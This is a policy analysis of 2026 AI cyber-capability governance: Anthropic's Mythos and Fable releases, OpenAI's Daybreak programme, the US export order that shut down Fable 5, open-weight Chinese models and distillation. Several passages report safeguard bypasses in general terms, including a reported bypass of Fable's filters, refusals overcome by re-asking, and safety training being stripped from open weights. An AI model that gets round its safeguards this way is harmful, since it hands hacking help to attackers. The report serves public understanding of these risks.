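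Withholding a single model would not have worked for long. On one hacking benchmark, Anthropic's general-purpose model Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 per cent with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7 per cent for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's verification programme now also covers its ordinary models.

OpenAI started with wide access and added vetting for customers who wanted fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced a limited preview of a specialised security model in May. Soon afterwards the company launched Daybreak, a broader programme that CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described as more open than Anthropic's but "still carefully gated".

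OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) divided the programme into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models with fewer filters. Daybreak Red adds models trained for hacking, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI measured how often each option completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
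|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The specialised model was no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, or was slightly worse, on some of OpenAI's other tests. Much of Daybreak Red's benefit to customers comes from fewer refusals rather than greater capability. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, which makes the programme more open than Glasswing was in the spring. Applicants must prove their identity and sign legal statements, and OpenAI monitors their use. Since September, individuals have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes their accounts harder to steal.

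ITPro reports that OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits also founded Patch the Planet, an initiative to help open-source maintainers turn bug reports into fixes, and that more than 30 projects joined, including curl and the programming language Python.

Both companies now offer everyone a filtered model and apply fewer restrictions to people they have checked, so a lot depends on how well the filters work. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try many times, so OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers risky.

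### Whether more defenders should have had it

Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that this kind of restriction mostly hinders defenders. He says attackers don't need a closed model, whose developer can monitor and block them, because they can run an open-weight model on their own machines, remove its safety training and train it further for hacking. Saxe puts open-weight models only a few months behind closed ones.

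Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers do. They outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. Skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation by traditional methods, so better tools help them less. In July, when Saxe was writing, attackers were mostly using AI to do familiar things faster, such as writing deceptive emails. He would give everyone access to the best closed models, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

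The usual defence of the restricted release is that it allows a head start on repairs. Rob Babb of the security company Seemplicity hoped that large organisations would fix the easiest flaws before attackers had competing models, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Signals Potential AI-Driven Shift in Cybersecurity*. People outside Project Glasswing benefit too. A hospital, for example, gets the repaired version of Firefox when it installs the update.

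The reply was strongest in April, when Mythos Preview was well ahead of other models at writing exploits and Anthropic had no adequate filters. The British AI Security Institute had found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks in 2025. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but the institute warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's jump. So attackers probably could not have got an equivalent elsewhere that spring, and releasing the model without filters would have helped them.

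Saxe's case became stronger over the following months, because once OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with filters, restricting a similar model to a few partners would have protected very little. His proposal of wide access with monitoring is also close to what Anthropic and OpenAI now do, although they still reserve the most dangerous help for vetted customers.

The head start was also shorter in practice than it looked, because a flaw remains dangerous until the software's maintainer has written a patch and users have installed it. Publishing the patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. No head start would be long enough for some equipment. One commenter quoted by InfoQ mentioned the hundreds of millions of embedded devices, the small computers inside other products, that owners cannot easily update.

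Some defenders lost more than others by being excluded from the release. Saxe says that attackers get into most networks through basic weaknesses, such as exposed administrator pages, outdated software and accounts protected only by a password. A hospital can fix these without Mythos. Independent researchers and small software companies lost more, because they could have used the model to check code that other people rely on. In June, when about 200 organisations had been offered the most advanced tools, Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need them.

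## The US order that took two AI models offline

Until June 2026, Anthropic decided who could use its Mythos models. On the evening of 12 June, the US Commerce Department forbade it to give two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreigner without a licence, and within hours the company switched both off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government lifted the controls eighteen days later without showing that it had been entitled to impose them.

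### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. He had planned to sign an executive order on AI and security on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony.

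Under the White House's revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early, and let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". In a programme like Project Glasswing, the government would therefore see a model before any of the other partners did. Press reports usually describe the 30 days as coming before public release instead.

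PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out that Trump had revoked a similar but mandatory requirement of the Biden administration on his first day back in office. The new order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises the government to require a licence or approval before a release, but this did not stop officials from using other laws.

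### From release to shutdown in three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which was less restricted. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before supplying the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) says the company reportedly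 had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

The letter allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as it explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. SpaceX had needed Ukraine's list of legitimate terminals to solve a similar problem. An AI company that verified every customer's identity could obey an order like Lutnick's without cutting off everyone, which would also give a government less reason to hold back from issuing one.

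Anthropic's staff held online meetings with officials over the following days and went to the Commerce Department on 15 June. Access then returned in stages:

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public, worldwide | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | General public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks about others |

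The 26 June approval covered the organisations on a list attached to a second letter from Lutnick. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), it also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

In return, Anthropic made commitments that went well beyond fixing one weakness. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a newly trained filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable even harder to use for defending networks. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, and a "significant" amount of computing power for government research. According to the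 Atlantic Council, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls recorded a promise to coordinate on future models.

### Two accounts of the weakness

Officials and Anthropic agree that outside researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how much this mattered and what happened before the letter. Anthropic has said the researchers were from Amazon.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's account. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a bypass that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the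 company to cooperate.

Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities and one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The government's letter contained no details of the concern, and the company called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that if every company had to recall products over such narrow weaknesses, all new releases of frontier models would stop.

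Most of the public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious Amazon's findings were. Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on hacking tools, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's.

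Even given Anthropic's tests, officials had reason to worry. Fable was Mythos with stronger safeguards, and someone who learned three days after the launch that one safeguard had failed could not be sure that evening what else would get through. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests, so a user could get past them without reaching anything dangerous. It added that no tester had found a "universal" bypass that opened up a wide range of hacking skills. This is a sensible design, but officials would have needed time to check that it was working. That could justify a pause of a few days more easily than one of two and a half weeks.

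Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order in Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member asked him about a *Wall Street Journal* story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments through the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But according to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre may have thought the safeguards were strong overall but still worried about one gap, or Anthropic may have reported only the most favourable part of its opinion.

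Amazon's role was also awkward because it is a major investor in Anthropic, rents it computing power, was one of the first Glasswing partners and sells its own AI models. Its investment gave it a reason not to exaggerate, since a shutdown could reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic. But officials who depend on a company with so many interests need their own experts to check what it tells them. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with government evaluators if doing so can lead to enforcement.

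Some people suspected that the order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that his department had been right to drop the company. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on models with comparable capabilities. But two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to restrict a new model, which suggests that its worries were not only about Anthropic.

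Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for rating such weaknesses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a bypass by how much it lets the user do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A shared scale would have given both sides a more useful basis for debate in June. But if officials adopt it, the companies will have written the standard for deciding when the government should act against them.

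### Is using a model an export?

The legal argument for the order has five steps, and the last is the weakest:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require licences for exports of dual-use goods, software and technology.
2. The department can send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a certain export. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. Kessler said that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.
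3. Lutnick's letter cited a regulation on exports that help certain countries' military intelligence services, and a section of the 2018 Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.
4. The licence requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's country.
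5. For the letter to cover ordinary customers, letting someone use a model over the internet must count as exporting or releasing it.

Step three also has a gap. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military intelligence regulation covers only certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the letter covered all foreigners. Lutnick did not say which intelligence uses he meant.

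To see the difficulty with step five, suppose a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa works at Anthropic's San Francisco office. If Anthropic gives the engineer a copy of Fable's weights, it has probably released the technology, and the deemed-export rule treats that release as an export to Canada. But if the engineer's cousin in Toronto asks Fable to summarise a contract, the weights stay on a server and only the summary crosses the border.

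The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that calling the second case an export would be "a considerable stretch". The Bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules and said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. It also exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule.

The department's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which a laboratory trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way, so a user who never sees the weights may still obtain some of what they contain. The essay argues in response that programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code, though with difficulty, yet the Bureau exempts object code.

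Rozenshtein also suggested that an answer from the model might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop something else on the control list, such as software for cyberattacks. This argument applies much better to a working exploit than to a contract summary. But the letter restricted the models themselves, whatever their answers contained. The existing American controls on hacking tools would also be a poor basis for a worldwide ban, because they exempt exports to most destinations.

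A Biden-era rule would have put some model weights on the control list directly. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, saying it would have stifled innovation. Even under that rule, the government would have had a clearer basis for controlling copies of the weights than for controlling remote use of the models.

Rozenshtein thought the legal authority for the order plausible, but he wrote before the letter became public. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, which analysed the published text, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay's judgement is better informed, though a court might still defer to the government on national security.

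Congress could remove much of the doubt. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. The bill had not become law when Lutnick sent his letter. Rozenshtein takes the House vote as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had built its platform around Fable. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, leaving little for a judge to cancel, so the case may end without a ruling on whether remote use is an export.

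Four members of the House, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technology. Kessler told Congress in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

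The United States had jurisdiction over Anthropic, and Anthropic's engineers could carry out the order. The order's weak legal basis did not delay the shutdown. Obeying and negotiating was the safer choice for Anthropic even if the order was unlawful. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, and it faced criminal penalties if it guessed wrong about the law. A lawsuit could also have taken months, as its cases against the Pentagon had.

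The order also complicates the argument between Bremmer and Drezner. Their examples of quick decisions came from companies, but here the Commerce Department forced a leading AI company to comply in one evening.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved partners

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but released it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* explains that the government asked for the limited release after the company showed it the models' capabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that this was "bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch.

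Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were roughly twenty partners and that the government had approved each one. PYMNTS, citing Politico, also described them as approved by the administration. OpenAI kept control of its release if it only sent officials a list, but if officials could remove names, they were choosing the customers for a commercial product with no law authorizing them to do so.

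The limited preview lasted twelve days. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The paper argues that the voluntary review has become compulsory in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

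Kessler's testimony supports them. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers would find it hard to refuse a request from a government that has just shut down a competitor's product.

Even "licensing" may be too generous a word for this arrangement. A company that applies for an ordinary export licence can read the rules beforehand and appeal against a refusal, but OpenAI had no published standard to meet. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". The Center for American Progress worries that such secrecy could hide favouritism, for instance if officials gave one party's campaign committee early access to a model and refused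 the other party's.

### Gold Eagle

The June order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The administration announced it in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it was already operating, with support from the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and that open-source software providers were taking part.

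Gold Eagle deals with the backlog of unfixed bugs that Project Glasswing had exposed. Officials said the volume of findings made a shared review necessary, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*. A clearinghouse can stop several organisations from reporting the same bug to a volunteer maintainer, but the maintainer still has to write the patch unless the clearinghouse also provides people or money.

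Officials also confirmed that Gold Eagle would use Anthropic's Mythos. The government was planning to depend on it for civilian defence a few weeks after treating Mythos 5 as too dangerous for any foreigner to use. The Pentagon, which supports Gold Eagle, was still trying to remove Anthropic's models from its own systems. These policies show how much the government needs the companies it is trying to limit, although they are not strictly contradictory, because a tool can be both dangerous and useful.

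### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework at the start of August, an official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August it showed the framework to selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The administration had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

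Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During a 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because testing an early version might miss skills that later training adds.

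The framework excludes open-weight models, and nothing in it restricts them after release. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending it to such models. For now, a developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, but few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid a 30-day delay.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published. Open-source developers had mostly missed the August preview. A smaller company has to guess whether the rules apply to it while competing with large companies that have read the rules and can plan their releases around them.

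The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers. The public therefore could not inspect American pre-release review, which was formally voluntary but backed by the threat of another export order.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of the hacking tests could help a developer train its model to pass them. The Atlantic Council accepts this but wants the government to publish the criteria for restricting a model. It would also require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before officials suspended a widely used product. Congressional committees would see the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit would have made no difference in June, because the controls lasted 18 days. The written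 finding would have helped, because Anthropic could have answered it and Congress could have judged whether Amazon's report justified a shutdown.

### The allies' position

The European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had agreed with Anthropic on access to Mythos. Eleven days later, Lutnick's letter required a US licence for any foreigner to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the sudden loss of the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities and left them unsure what would follow.

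Allied governments had no formal part in the decision. Under the letter, Anthropic had to apply for the licences, so a foreign ministry or hospital could not apply for itself. After the approval of 26 June, a French engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but the French government could not. At the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over its international Glasswing partners, though it was about to restore Fable to the public worldwide.

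The order may have protected allies too. If the weakness was as serious as Sacks said, criminals could have used Fable against a German bank as easily as an American one. But neither Germany's government nor its banks could weigh that risk against the loss of a defensive tool, because US officials published no evidence.

The episode also strengthened the case for what European officials call digital sovereignty. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), an Indian analysis, observes that the American government shaped the release of two of the most powerful AI models within a few weeks, and considers what this means for AI sovereignty elsewhere. Any country that relies on a closed American model now has to allow for Washington suddenly withdrawing it, and buying from a different American company would not remove that risk.

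In August it was unclear whether foreign governments could become "trusted partners" under the new framework. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October, Conner was still asking whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5 before its release, may be unable to do the same with the next American model.

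## Open-weight models and Chinese developers

The June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, which was possible because Anthropic had kept their weights to itself. In the same month, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, judged that it was probably better at hacking than any other open-weight model at the time. Because its weights are public, nobody can now switch GLM-5.2 off, including Z.ai and the Chinese government.

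### What a developer gives up by publishing

Anthropic could cut off the Discord group that had got into Mythos Preview because the model ran on servers it controlled. By contrast, someone who downloads published weights runs the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see the requests and has no account to close. Anyone who has the file can also pass it on.

Users can also run open-weight models without the developer's safeguards. Filters that check requests and answers run on the developer's servers, so they aren't included when someone downloads the weights. Safety training is part of the weights, but users can remove it, as Saxe noted, and often they don't need to. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of its hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by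 asking again.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, published Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. A licence may restrain legitimate businesses such as banks, but a criminal who has the model weights has little reason to comply with it.

Publishing weights has benefits, some of which come from the same loss of control. A hospital can run the model without sending its data to anyone, and it cannot lose access because of a company or government decision, as Fable's customers did in June. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach that involved OpenAI. A critic in the same article thought the benefit to defenders was overstated, because hospitals cannot change their tactics within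 a week as ransomware gangs can.

### How far open models trail closed ones

UK AISI and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* both express the gap in time, by asking how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight model does now:

| Published | Measured by | Skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
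| July 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI's estimate of the gap was smaller than in 2025, so open-weight models were catching up on its tests, while Epoch AI's general figures showed the gap widening slightly. UK AISI gives a range because it used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, which require a long series of steps, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

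Kimi K3, released in July, was stronger than GLM-5.2, but it trailed the leading American models by much more on some tasks than on others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never wrote an exploit that ran an attacker's own code, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. But it took over the simulated network called The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview had become the first model to do that only in April. Kimi K3's average attempt was much worse than those of the leading American models, but an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

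Repeated attempts with open-weight models are also cheap. UK AISI estimates that a long run on one of its networks costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models they resembled.

For some attacks, a model six months behind the best is good enough. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the update. For this kind of attack, the model only has to produce an exploit before the update reaches users.

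### Where a government can still intervene

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

Until a model's weights are published, they are as easy to control as those of any closed model, but only the developer's home state can order the developer to withhold them. American and British testers examined Kimi K3 during the eleven days between its launch and the planned publication of its weights. They could warn people about what they found but could not delay the release. The United States has not ordered its own developers to withhold weights from publication either. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the rescinded Biden-era control on model weights covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer could therefore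 have avoided the control by publishing its model's weights.

After a model's weights are published, a government can regulate the companies that host it. The largest open-weight models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, so many users rent access from a cloud company, which can monitor requests and close accounts much as Anthropic does. A government could also order sites on its territory to remove the file containing the weights. These measures would stop a careless amateur, but a competent criminal could get the file elsewhere and load it onto ordinary rented servers.

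Controls on chips can limit future models more effectively than existing ones. Chinese developers want processors from the American company Nvidia, so the United States can put pressure on them by restricting Nvidia's sales. In 2026 it both loosened and tightened its policy. In January the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began judging applications from China case by case. According to Baker McKenzie, the conditions include testing by an independent American laboratory and checks on customers and remote users.

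Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may have obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May, the department issued stricter guidance, saying that a company headquartered in China needed a licence wherever it received the chips, and that this had been the rule since 2023. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the guidance let "bona fide" data centres keep using chips they already had, but did not define the term.

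A Chinese laboratory could still train a model on rented Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because the licence applies to the chips, officials do not have to argue that using a computer from abroad is an export, which was the weakest step in the legal case for the June order. The Remote Access Security Act would control remote use directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

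Enforcing the November rule will depend on data centre operators knowing who their customers really are. Russia obtained Starlink terminals through intermediaries, and a Chinese laboratory could try to rent computing power in the same way. Training a frontier model would be harder to hide, however, because it takes a large number of chips running for a long time.

### The dispute over distillation

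A developer short of chips can save some work by distilling a stronger model. The usual method is to open many accounts with an American company, ask its model many questions and train on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese laboratories using 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so an individual account need not look suspicious.

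On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of doing this on an "industrial scale" since 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker charge than ordering them.

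China had already rejected a similar accusation from the White House in April, which its embassy called "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. But China apparently finds distillation less acceptable when its own companies are the target. FDD (2026) reports that its commerce ministry was discussing tougher criminal penalties in July for people who distil Chinese models.

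It is uncertain how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. The American agencies wrote that it forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an obvious interest in how the question is answered.

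The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so poor at writing exploits. This is plausible, because American companies filter such requests and gave few people access to Mythos, so training on their models' public answers would do little to improve a model's ability to write exploits. But a company with too few chips to train that ability itself would also end up with a model that was poor at it. Comparing a model trained on American models' answers with an otherwise identical one trained without them would help settle the question, but only the developers could easily do this, and they have little reason to publish the result.

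### How the Chinese state governs its developers

China regulates AI services earlier and in more detail than the United States does. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The model's output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not undermine the state. Users must register under their real identities.

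These rules mainly govern a model's output to people in China, so a model could pass every political test and still be good at hacking into banks. The rules do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, and they do not require a licence to publish weights for foreigners to download.

The state also has less formal ways to influence companies. Large private firms have Communist Party committees, and state funds have taken small stakes with board seats in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin, soon after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. American regulators have less discretion, as Anthropic's victory in the California court shows.

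Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing can stop companies from publishing weights, so its decision not to block DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 means it did not consider them an unacceptable risk. Publishing brings Chinese companies attention, talent and investment, and puts Chinese technology into products around the world. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead the government to restrict it, because anyone who used a model to organise protests would still have to reach people through platforms that the state monitors. He thinks the danger of cyberattacks on China is more likely to do so.

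The claim that technology companies have become sovereign fits China poorly. In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba says that some Chinese companies have successfully lobbied to change draft rules. But influencing a rule before it takes effect is very different from refusing a government's request, as Musk refused Ukraine's. The Chinese government loses control later, when a company publishes a model's weights, because even a completely obedient company cannot recall them.

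### Beijing's draft controls

In July 2026 China's commerce ministry talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possible limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. On 16 October it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technology that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

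The ministry's spokesperson explained in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a published question-and-answer session, how the draft would treat AI technology on the restricted list:

| How the technology goes abroad | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use the model online or through an app | No control |
| The company installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| The company installs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
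| The company releases the technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| The technology is already public | No control |

This is almost the reverse of the June order, which cut foreigners off from a model they could use only online. China would regulate transfers of the technology but not its online use. That is closer to the ordinary meaning of an export control, and it makes more sense technically because the developer can still stop an online service.

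A company would have to apply even for an automatic licence, so officials would learn of a release in advance. They could later make approval harder without writing a new law. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes the draft as a sign that Beijing wants people to know it can stop open releases, though it is not doing so.

If officials counted any general-purpose model that can write malicious code as banned technology, Z.ai might be unable to publish the next GLM. The ministry says most entries have specific technical thresholds, which should reduce this risk, but the Wassenaar members also thought they had defined intrusion software precisely. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 15 November and that exporters must meanwhile register certain transfers.

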